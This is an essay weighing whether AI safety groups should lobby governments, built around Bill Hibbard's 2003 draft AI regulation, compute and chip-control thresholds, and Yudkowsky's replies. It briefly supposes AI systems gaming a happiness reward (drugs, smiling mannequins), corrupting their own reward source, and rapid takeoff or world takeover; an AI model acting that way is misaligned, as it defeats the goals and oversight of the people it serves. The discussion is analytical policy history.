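# Should AI Safety Groups Work Through Governments? The Argument For and Against, in Nine Cases

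## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing grave harm, including causing human extinction. The people who work on it have disagreed about politics for more than twenty years. Some want to ask legislatures, regulators and treaty bodies to restrict dangerous AI. Others think asking is futile or makes matters worse, and would rather spend their time and money elsewhere. Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) made an early and blunt case for going to governments. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was criticising the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that meant to build safe AI itself and expected nothing good from Congress. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now argues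 for an international halt to advanced AI development.

The question is whether AI safety groups should work through existing institutions, meaning legislatures, regulators, courts, elections and treaty bodies as they now operate. People often treat two separate issues as one. The practical issue is whether laws and treaties would reduce the danger. The issue of legitimacy is who has the right to decide how much risk everybody else runs. Someone can expect a parliament to write a useless AI law and still think that the decision belongs to parliament.

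### Friendly, narrow and superintelligent AI

Friendly AI was SIAI's name for its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main theorist, set it out at near-book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which used the term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition is stricter than the everyday word suggests because it also covers AI at every level above that one, so a friendly AI's goals must stay good for humanity even when it becomes far more intelligent than people. A safeguard that works only while the AI is less intelligent than its makers, or only while it believes something false, does not count because it will fail later.

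Narrow AI does one kind of task. For example, a bank may use a program to flag card payments that do not fit a customer's habits. The program may spot fraud better than any clerk, but it cannot draft a letter or plan a route. Narrow AI can also be very strong at its task. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beats the best human players. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* contrasts narrow AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can manage.

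Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary distinguishes a weak form, which thinks like a human but enormously faster, from a strong form, which is about as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI that is "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The difference between "most" and "all" would matter to a court, though campaigners mostly do not care about it.

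Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so legal proposals tend to use a substitute that inspectors can measure, such as computing power. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by either a machine's speed in operations per second or the total number of operations used to train a system. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Compute is a crude measure because each year better methods get more ability from the same number of operations, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

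### How fast, and why it matters to a legislature

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes it as a feedback loop that ends with a machine vastly more intelligent than the smartest human. Scher and colleagues worry about a version in which AI systems take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

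The climb is usually called takeoff. Yudkowsky's glossary puts a hard takeoff at hours or days, and the Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* puts a soft one at years or decades. The months-to-years scenario falls between them. For a dispute about politics, it makes more sense to call a takeoff hard if it is too fast for institutions to respond and soft if they have time. An eighteen-month takeoff could then be hard for a parliament that needs three years to pass a law and soft for an agency that can order a shutdown in an afternoon.

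A hard takeoff would defeat laws that react to harm. It weakens the case for laws passed beforehand much less, provided that the trigger is something an inspector can see in advance, such as a very large training run. People who cite takeoff speed as a reason to ignore governments sometimes overlook this distinction. But early laws also fail if the dangerous system could come from a small project that no inspector would notice.

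### Two meanings of "narrow"

Hibbard used the word "narrow" to describe whose interests an AI serves, not how many kinds of task it can do, as in "narrow AI". He feared AI that would serve the "narrow interests" of the wealthy organisations that own it, which are profit for a company and political and military power for a government. He did not have single-task programs in mind, since he expected these machines to run on five-billion-dollar computers and form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

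A system can fit either meaning without fitting the other. A program that only picks the next video in a feed is narrow AI, but it may put its owner's advertising income ahead of the viewer's interests. A general system far beyond human ability might serve everyone, if its makers knew how to build it that way.

Hibbard's 2003 argument for regulation targeted owners' narrow interests, while most campaigns of 2025 and 2026 target general systems and would leave task-specific ones alone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the clearest account of where the line between the two kinds of system might run. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he sorts AI by three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems with only one, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous),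 a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable at one thing). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need careful management. He would keep the "gates" closed only to systems that combine all three.

Under this scheme, a limit on computing power would still allow a lot of valuable narrow AI. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as many computing operations as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. He also concedes that the line is less clear than his diagram shows. Greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and a very capable general system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous.

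The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, has the same structure. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives the statement's text and also praises AI tools.

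Winning all of this would address part of Hibbard's worry. Nobody could own a superintelligence, so nobody could use one to entrench a fortune or a government, and Aguirre calls that the most important step against concentrated power. But the video feed would continue as before. Aguirre proposes separate measures for this gap, including AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. Hibbard's regulator might license a superintelligence whose values protected all humans, whereas the 2025 statement would forbid it until the scientists and the public were satisfied. Evidence that governments can enforce a prohibition therefore does not show that they can regulate an AI's values, or the reverse.

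### What else a safety group could do

A group that doesn't work through governments needs another way to use its money. SIAI's plan was to build safe AI first. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the best way to influence the order in which technologies arrive is nearly always to speed up the one you prefer. Every extra supporter then helps a little, whereas a campaign for regulation achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass a law. But the group has to succeed before richer rivals do, and its own project adds another competitor.

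Technical research without politics is more modest. Researchers look for ways to make an AI's goals match what people intend (the alignment problem), publish what they find, and leave developers to apply it. A lot depends on how much extra work safety takes. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected it to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of a project, so a careful team would fall only slightly behind a careless one. Scher and colleagues now write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, a developer that waits for the research will fall behind one that does not.

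Reliance on company commitments means trusting developers to keep their promises to test their systems or to stop at some danger point. The public seems sceptical. *Taking control* (2023) collected polling in which 82% of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. That figure is three years old and comes from a paper arguing for new laws, and distrust does not show that the promises fail. The developers' incentives are a better reason for doubt. Scher and colleagues describe the worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem, where each expects the others to go on if it stops. They report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him.

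Another option is to protest from outside, through demonstrations at company offices, boycotts, and appeals to engineers to resign. But when protesters demand a law, they are working through institutions, and Hibbard wanted a strong public movement for that purpose.

### The arguments for and against

The main practical argument for engagement is that only the state can bind a powerful developer. A company with enough money can ignore a nonprofit's advice and may outspend any rival that takes it, but it cannot so easily ignore a law enforced by courts and police. The argument is harder to make for developers abroad, whom one country's law may not reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is why they want a treaty.

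The other argument for engagement is that the public deserves a say. If a technology could end everyone's job or everyone's life, its builders should not decide alone. This would hold even if governments were bad at the work. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports polling from the organisers of the 2025 statement, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The polling measures which way people lean when asked, but not how much they care or what they would give up.

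The oldest objection to engagement is that officials lack the competence to regulate AI. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He expected lawmakers to choose safeguards that sounded unbreakable, and he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court check compliance. A law that only stops certain projects does not have to meet so high a standard.

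Critics also call the process too slow, since drafting, voting and litigation take years while new systems arrive every few months. Many also expect industry to win through regulatory capture, in which rules serve a regulated firm or an organised interest instead of the public. In the United States, an industry can also press for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, or fund a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Aguirre grants most of this. He calls existing governance slow, often captured and increasingly distrusted, but he thinks that is a reason to repair and supplement it.

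The last objection, and the most awkward for campaigners, is that a minister they convince that AI may become the most powerful technology in history might decide that the country must have it first. One of the four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, is a US national project that races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Barnett sees an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the one built around an off switch and a halt. Aguirre doubts that an American "Manhattan project" would bring AGI much closer, since investment is already about as high as it can go, but he expects it to provoke a matching project in China and make international agreements much harder. A warning that led to such a project could therefore do harm even without speeding up the technology.

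If governments are too slow and too ignorant to restrain AI, it is a little odd to fear that they will race effectively to develop it. Both objections can be true, because paying for a crash programme is easier than writing a good rule, but anyone who makes both should explain this.

### Two charges of disdain for democracy

Each side accuses the other of looking down on the public, but on opposite grounds. People who stay out of politics face the charge that Hibbard made against SIAI, "contempt for the democratic process". He objected that a small group, sure of its own good intentions, proposed to settle humanity's future in a laboratory without asking anyone.

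People who work through governments face the opposite charge. A few experts with rich donors can pay for advisers, help draft bills and spend money on elections. Elected bodies pass the resulting laws, but most voters may never have heard of the people who shaped them. Yudkowsky gave an early version of this worry in 2001, as a reason for not seeking a law himself. He wrote that the principle "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly, and that it stops working as soon as somebody else says the same thing.

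Critics can therefore blame a safety group whether or not it works through governments, and sometimes the same critic makes both charges. In each case, they object to a few people deciding for everyone, either in a laboratory or in a minister's office. To answer both charges, a group would have to make its demands publicly and accept that it might lose, in a committee vote or at an election.

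## Bill Hibbard's 2003 proposal to regulate AI through elected government

Bill Hibbard specialized in computer graphics, not policy. He was the principal author of Vis5D, a free program that displays weather data in three dimensions, at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) recalled that he had thought about machines more intelligent than people since taking an AI course in 1969. He expected voters to welcome a rule that made such machines care about all humans, much as they welcome safety rules for cars and household chemicals. A year later, in *Public Education and Control*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Hibbard (2002) argued that intelligent machines would serve everyone only if the public understood the issues and took control of the design.

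His critique of SIAI, dated 9 May 2003, applied this general view to one organisation's plan. He posted it to two mailing lists, AGI and SL4, and defended it for the next three weeks in messages with the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Most members of SL4 opposed regulation. Hibbard claimed no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes his political instincts as "somewhat libertarian".

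### Why owners matter more than researchers

The argument begins with who will own the most powerful AI. Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and he thought many of them would want to serve everyone. But he expected them to lose control of those ideas by publishing them, selling them or developing them for hire, or because a government seized them. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, gave an example of government seizure. In 1977 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, filed a patent application for an encryption device. By Hibbard's account, the US government took over the work and threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised it. Hibbard added that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress such research, so the case doesn't show that a state can keep control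 of an idea it has seized.

Hibbard thought that the AI's owners, not their employees, would decide what it tried to achieve, and that they would pass on their own aims of profit or power. On 11 May he warned that an AI built for profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

His 2014 book gives a fuller illustration, in which a company called Omniscience supplies everybody with an electronic companion and connects them all to one central AI, which learns how billions of people influence each other. No human can understand what the AI has learned, so the chief executive gives up and tells it to maximise profits. Hibbard pointed out that a person given that instruction would balance it against norms such as not stealing, while the AI would follow those norms only if somebody had included them.

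Finally, Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could make the owners behave differently, by pushing elected government to regulate them. An agency would monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He also wanted the rules to define their terms. SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without a rigorous standard, and he thought wealthy owners would define them to suit themselves. Even a group that had found the right design would need a way to impose it on everybody else. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked how SIAI could do that without government, unless it meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments reacted.

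The claim about ownership has held up well. A few companies with enormous data centres now build the most capable systems, and hobbyists cannot build anything close to them. The claim about values is cruder, because a company that wants profit may still train its AI to be honest and helpful if customers pay for that. The last step is the hardest to defend. The argument treats governments both as the solution and as one of the owners to fear, depending on whether the public firmly controls them. The proposal therefore relies on a mass movement for safe AI, which did not exist in 2003.

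### Prohibit, leave alone or regulate

On 26 May Hibbard set out three choices for governments. They could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000. They could allow it without regulation, which was SIAI's position. Or they could allow it and regulate it. Hibbard called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives and admitted that it might fail.

Hibbard thought a ban on AI was impossible for both political and technical reasons. People would want the benefits, and nobody could agree on when to stop a technology that keeps creating wealth and relieving people of work. As the tools matured, outlaws would be able to build AI unless the whole world gave up technological progress. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) added that nobody could persuade every government to join a ban, and that a complete ban would be shameful given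 how much good the technology could do. He also thought it was politically impossible to leave AI unregulated, because once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, the public would become afraid and politicians would have to act.

Three days later Hibbard proposed, as the strict version of his plan, to outlaw every powerful learning machine outside a single government project. If inspectors could find illegal projects under that rule, they could presumably find them under a general ban. One difference is that a permanent ban would have to be enforced indefinitely, while Hibbard's rule had to hold only until the singularity, his word for the point at which machine intelligence rises very quickly to very high levels. Safe AIs would then take over enforcement. He also thought that a lawful project with huge resources would draw designers away from illegal ones, whereas a ban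 would leave ambitious designers with no lawful project to join.

Among the many objections that SL4's members sent Hibbard was that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs. He called this an ignorant prejudice and pointed to the government employees who had worked on the atomic bomb and others who were looking for cures for diseases. His better answer was that the designer would have to convince officials that a design was safe, so they would not have to work it out unaided. He had earlier compared this to nuclear power, noting that Americans expect officials to check designs and operations, and that public doubts had stopped the building of new nuclear plants in the United States. Hibbard saw this as democracy at work, but a reader who wants the benefits of AI might take it as a warning.

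Another objection was that regulation slows down honest projects and lets dishonest ones win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would be slowed too, because they would have to hide their computers, designers and network connections, while honest projects could receive government funding. He put the federal budget at about $2.3 trillion and said he could easily imagine a safe AI project on that scale. His answer is reasonable if the rival is an outlaw group in hiding, but it does not work against a rival that operates openly under another country's laws.

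Hibbard called that problem "disturbing", and his answer was the weakest of the three. He observed that non-democracies were gradually disappearing, that democracies were learning to work together, and that democracies were richer and so might create a safe superintelligence first. China has not become a democracy, and its AI companies are now close behind the American ones.

Members of the list also complained that nobody can know what an AI is thinking. Hibbard agreed, but he thought an inspector had to check the AI's values instead, because an AI would try to satisfy the values its makers gave it. That belief shaped all of the regulation he later drafted.

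### The draft regulation of 29 May

Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation in enough detail for a government to enforce it. Hibbard answered with a one-sentence rule and some definitions. Under this rule, the makers of any machine that can learn and runs at N or more operations per second could give it only one initial reinforcement value, "human happiness". A reinforcement value is what a learning machine is rewarded for, so it repeats behaviour that brings more of it.

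He defined learning very broadly, as any change over time in how a system responds to inputs. He defined happiness more technically. Experts in human behaviour would first train a simpler program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program's output would then serve as the reward for the more powerful machine. The word "initial" matters because he expected the machine to build on this simple reward as it learned about the world. He compared the machine to a baby, which starts by liking warmth, milk and smiles and develops a rich attachment to its mother.

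Hibbard guessed at 10^15 for N, or a million billion operations per second. He wanted N high enough to avoid restricting harmless programs such as weather forecasting, and low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a human. A harmless learning program that needed more speed could get an exemption, with inspections to check how its owner used it. Courts would settle disputes, with lawyers on both sides and expert witnesses.

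The rule is attractive because an official could check whether a machine runs above N and whether its reward comes from the approved program. But the reward itself is a problem. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy it with a euphoric drug or with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells this example with smileys.

Hibbard saw part of the danger in 2001, when he warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, yet his 2003 draft has no safeguard against that. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) replaced short-term euphoria with long-term life satisfaction, gave unhappiness more weight than happiness, and proposed counting every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that a machine would always try to avoid deaths. Each of these changes makes the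 rule less dangerous but also harder for an inspector to check.

The draft also fits today's AI poorly. A language model first learns to predict text and is trained on human reactions only later, if at all. Under a strict reading of "only initial reinforcement value", this training would be illegal above N. But a chatbot might not count as "learning" at all if its underlying program no longer changes after release.

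### How the government would enforce it

Hibbard described two of the possible versions of enforcement. In the strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above N. He modelled this on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Contractors could take part, and several designs could compete inside the project, as two bomb designs had. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design.

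The less strict version kept the government project but also allowed private ones under licence. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to prove to them that the design complied with the regulation. How much this differs from a ban depends on what designers can prove. Hibbard's test was fairly easy to pass, since it concerned only the source of the reward. If designers had to prove instead that the AI was safe, and if MIRI's treaty drafters are right that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, an honest inspector would have to refuse every licence.

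To catch illegal projects, Hibbard proposed that governments impose conditions on computer chips at the factory, since few factories can make them. He wanted controls on any single chip faster than N/M, with M set at 1,000 or 10,000. Using his guess for N, the threshold would be 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. An illegal project using only uncontrolled chips would need at least M of them to reach N, and a cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide. A controlled chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and it would shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of controlled chips and let only certified, inspected server centres buy them.

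Hibbard took the idea of a self-disabling chip from the Trusted Computing Platform Architecture, a plan to build copyright protection into every computer. He acknowledged in the draft that he opposed that plan. In *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?*, Hibbard (2003) had compared it to a government chip in everyone's head, because it could control everything people said and heard online. He could consistently oppose the copyright chip and support a safety chip if the danger from AI is large enough, and he had complained in the same column that copyright enforcement protected property and not lives. But he also worried that such chips give institutions much greater control over individuals, and a safety chip raises the same concern.

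Police would use informers in addition to the technical controls. An ambitious AI project needs expert designers, and Hibbard expected some of them to take bribes or to quarrel and report each other. He proposed treaties for other countries, like those that control certain weapons. The treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above N. International bodies would coordinate regulation and inspection, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

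### One Nvidia chip against N

In 2003 no computer could yet reach N. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like Japan's Earth Simulator centre, and he linked to a photograph of it. The centre's supercomputer ran at 4×10^13 operations per second, or 4% of N.

The H100 is a single data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Whether it breaks Hibbard's limit depends on how a court counts an operation. The speeds below are Nvidia's published figures for the SXM version, in trillions of operations per second, so N is 1,000.

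| Type of arithmetic | Published speed | Chips needed to reach N |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, standard | 34 | 30 |
| 64-bit, on the chip's matrix units | 67 | 15 |
| 16-bit, on the matrix units | 1,979 | 1 |
| 8-bit, on the matrix units | 3,958 | 1 |

In 2003, people usually rated supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps many digits of each number and which scientists need to simulate the climate. By that measure, one H100 roughly matches the whole facility in Hibbard's photograph but stays far below N. AI developers mostly use fewer digits. One chip runs at about twice N in 16-bit arithmetic and about four times N in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer accused of exceeding the limit could dispute even the 16-bit figure, because it assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. Without that shortcut, the chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second, roughly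 1% below N.

Under the draft, a university laboratory that trained a modest model on a single H100 would need an exemption or a happiness reward, though no one thinks that one H100 is more intelligent than a human. The controls on individual chips are even more outdated. Hibbard thought that 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for home users and was about the limit of progress in chips, but games consoles have been faster than that for more than a decade. Even the slowest H100 speed in the table is 34 times higher.

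As chips get faster, harmless users exceed a fixed computing limit, which is a reason to raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because they achieve more with the same computing power. A law therefore needs to give an official the power to change the limit, and lobbyists will target that official.

Speed is also a poor measure of how much training a machine has done. Later drafters tend to count the total operations in a training run instead. A machine running at exactly N would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

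### Wild cards and "the consent of the governed"

Hibbard listed three events that could wreck his plan. Some new technology, such as quantum computing, might let anyone with $100 million build devices capable of 10^30 operations per second. Novamente, an AI project of the time, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein might spend his truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

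The joke about the consoles points to a real gap in the proposal. Each console ran at a few billion operations per second, far below the limit for a single chip, but a million of them would add up to several times N. No chip would have shut itself down, so the police would have had to notice the purchase. Novamente is a more serious problem because hardware controls wouldn't catch an AI that needs so little hardware. Hibbard didn't have a fix for any of the three. He wrote that no plan can meet every contingency and that governments would have to adapt.

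His last heading was "The consent of the governed", and his argument there does not depend on N or on chips. People resist changes that others force on them. If an AI grew quickly without eliminating governments at once, frightened governments might fight what he called a "national security war over AI". That is a practical reason to involve the public early. He also argued on moral grounds that anyone who respects humanity enough to want it to be safe should respect people enough to seek their agreement. This moral reason would stand even if every detail of the draft failed. However, seeking consent does not guarantee safety, because an informed public might agree to a dangerous project for the sake of the wealth.

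### What has lasted

Several parts of the plan resemble later proposals. MIRI's draft treaty also uses computing power to determine when its rules apply, and it relies on international agreement. Like Hibbard's licences, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers. The plan's most durable idea is probably that a regulator should monitor the large, expensive and visible inputs to AI, because ideas and programs are much easier to hide.

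The happiness rule has lasted least well, and Hibbard himself moved away from it. In his 2014 book, he proposed that an AI should learn human values statistically. He also discussed the possibility that an AI might corrupt the source of its own reward, which he treated as a problem for designers to solve. By then he had become less confident about legislation too. Around 2015 he told Luke Muehlhauser, in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for MIRI, that some form of regulation was inevitable but that "armies of lawyers", helped by the AI systems being regulated, would make it very complicated. He compared the 37-page American banking law of 1933 with the 848-page law of 2010, and a one-sentence rule was unlikely to survive that kind of process.

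In 2003 Hibbard wrote that real machine intelligence was "decades away" because no research was making progress on what he called the grounding problem. He argued that a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He expected further years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. More than two decades have passed, so his forecast was not absurd, but his reason for it looks much weaker. Language models that learned mainly from text now write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, although people still dispute how much they understand. Hibbard also admitted to Muehlhauser that he had lost a bet, made in 1983, that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013.

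Hibbard thought regulation would be counter-productive in 2003 and expected the political drive for it to arrive once machines showed real intelligence. Waiting for that moment works only if people can agree that it has come. They still disagree about whether any machine is really intelligent, so a legislature that waited for agreement would not yet have acted.

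## The Singularity Institute's reply and the charge of contempt for democracy

Yudkowsky had argued against regulation two years before Hibbard proposed it. *Creating Friendly AI* spends a few pages on the subject, and Hibbard opened his critique by quoting its prediction that Congress would adopt "completely unworkable" rules. He cited the passage as section 4.2.1, though it is section 6.2.1 in the MIRI edition. SIAI's case against working through governments comes mostly from those pages and from the messages Yudkowsky sent to the AGI and SL4 mailing lists in May 2003.

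### Why Yudkowsky expected Congress to fail

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the public already had some protection, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to make an AI friendly. If Congress intervened, he thought, it would replace their judgement with whatever a committee found plausible. Every compulsory safety feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable", "nonremovable" or something similar. He thought people liked such words because they imagined the AI as a prisoner trying to escape. His own design let the AI modify itself and treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what they wanted, and he expected anyone who was thinking about prisoners to call that a loophole.

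Yudkowsky's argument against review boards is more careful. A board can be useful even if it knows no more than the average researcher, as long as it knows more than the people running one of the leading projects and can correct them. But it will also impose its ideas on all the projects that know better, and he expected this to do more harm than good. He may have given too little weight to the harm one bad project could do. He thought most kinds of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction, so a board that hampered nine good projects and stopped a fatal one would be well worth having, unless the delay let another reckless project finish first.

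Yudkowsky also thought courts were a problem, because he did not see how an inspector could check whether a programmer had avoided rationalising when explaining morality to an AI. Guidelines for nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for that encryption. Yudkowsky compared a rule against rationalising to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

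Yudkowsky also doubted that a narrow bill would stay narrow. In his 1999 message *Principle of Nonsuppression*, he warned that people who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". His email signature at the time included "Voting for Libertarians". Hibbard's instincts were somewhat libertarian too, so party politics probably doesn't explain much of their disagreement.

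The argument about bright researchers is the weakest part of the 2001 case. Skill at building AI is not the same as care in using it, and Yudkowsky explains in his own text why the protection bright researchers offer would fade. As computers get faster, people need less understanding to build an AI but just as much to make it friendly. By May 2003 he was warning that people with no real understanding might "brute-force" AI on a big enough machine. If they can, the leading project may be the one with the most computers.

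### Why he thought a ban would be worse

Yudkowsky thought Bill Joy's proposal to give up AI was even less likely to work than regulation. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish the technology. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed, and that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He thought the countries that obeyed a ban would stop while chips kept improving, putting AI within reach of other countries, then factions, and eventually one hacker in a basement. He told anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since those have few civilian uses. Brian Atkins, a director of SIAI, had asked in 2000 whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed.

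Yudkowsky used invented numbers to show how panic could mislead people. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of removing the danger completely and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). An alternative with a certain 20% risk is far safer, though it may feel worse because it gives up on removing the danger. In a 2001 email, Yudkowsky said he had explained why slowing down increases risk, and he asked his opponent to explain in equal detail why slowing down would reduce it.

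The arithmetic is correct, but the 90% depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that a ban would stop careful researchers without stopping progress in chips. If the ban covered chips too, a rogue project's task would not get easier every year. Hibbard included chip controls in his 2003 draft, and Yudkowsky later supported a treaty. Neither fact proves that governments could enforce such limits, but the 2001 text dismissed the possibility in a few sentences.

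### Accidents, conflicts and six assumptions

Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's critique within a day. Hibbard had warned about trusting the good intentions of individuals, and Yudkowsky extended the warning to the good intentions and competence of governments. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and the danger is that somebody will do it by accident. In the reply of 10 May he argued that there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it ones that fairly represented all of humanity. They should also make it able to improve those values, he said, because a civilisation that froze its morality for the next billion years would do terrible harm. Someone who lacked this knowledge would get an AI that did something else entirely. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

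This is a good answer to someone who thinks that an AI will simply do what its owner tells it, but a weaker reason to ignore owners. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone skilled enough to build a friendly AI would use it for something "small and mean", but he offered no evidence beyond his sense of what such skill requires. Conflicts of interest also cause accidents. A company that wants to beat its rivals may cut its testing short, even if its directors sincerely want everyone to live. Hibbard made this point on 26 May, writing that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for "mildly selfish motives".

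Yudkowsky's other main claim was that rules can't substitute for understanding. He said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He allowed that simple, foolproof rules might exist, though perhaps people could write them down only after the singularity. He may be right about instructions for building an AI, but a rule can also keep people from starting, as the law stops most laymen from performing surgery.

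He then listed six beliefs about AI that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard answered each one the next day.

| Belief that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", and intelligence means understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everybody has much the same theory | Efficient algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of them |
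| No AI improves itself rapidly, and everyone's AI advances at about the same rate | He asked where this had come from, since his book discussed how AIs evolve |
| Anyone can reliably give an AI any morality | He had never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Americans already expect this of officials who regulate nuclear power |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and public control over them is worth the loss of the builders' greater competence | AIs built for profit or military victory would have very different effects on society |

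Hibbard's replies are rather brisk, and he could have said more simply that regulation doesn't need most of the list. If nobody can reliably give an AI a morality, that weakens the case for his own happiness rule but strengthens the case for stopping unsafe projects. Officials who can't understand a design can still refuse permission until its makers prove it is safe. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, similarly told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms, as they do in other powerful industries.

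Hibbard gave too little attention to Yudkowsky's belief about which choices are worth voting on. Yudkowsky saw nothing for voters to decide about settings inside the AI, such as whose values it would follow. But the public also has an interest in whether anyone switches the AI on, how soon, and at what risk of killing everyone. A developer who expects fame or a fortune for being first may accept a 10% risk that other people would refuse. Voters can understand that choice without knowing how the AI works.

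### "Ordinary politics" and the speed of takeoff

In his reply of 10 May, Yudkowsky also made a large concession. He was worried about AI that "goes FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff, not about programs owned by powerful organisations that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. If officials could also understand what was in dispute, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics". On this view, a legislature could deal with a program that sets insurance prices or picks the news people read, and with a good part of what Hibbard feared from profit-seeking owners.

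Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who led the Novamente project, wrote in a message of 23 May, quoted by Hibbard, that the key division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. A gradual approach gives time for regulation and peer review, but most of what SIAI said made more sense if one project might suddenly leap ahead. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard" and did not find that reassuring. He liked some of the institute's work, and had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he agreed that the institute's argument from hard takeoff to disaster followed from its premises, but he still rejected those premises.

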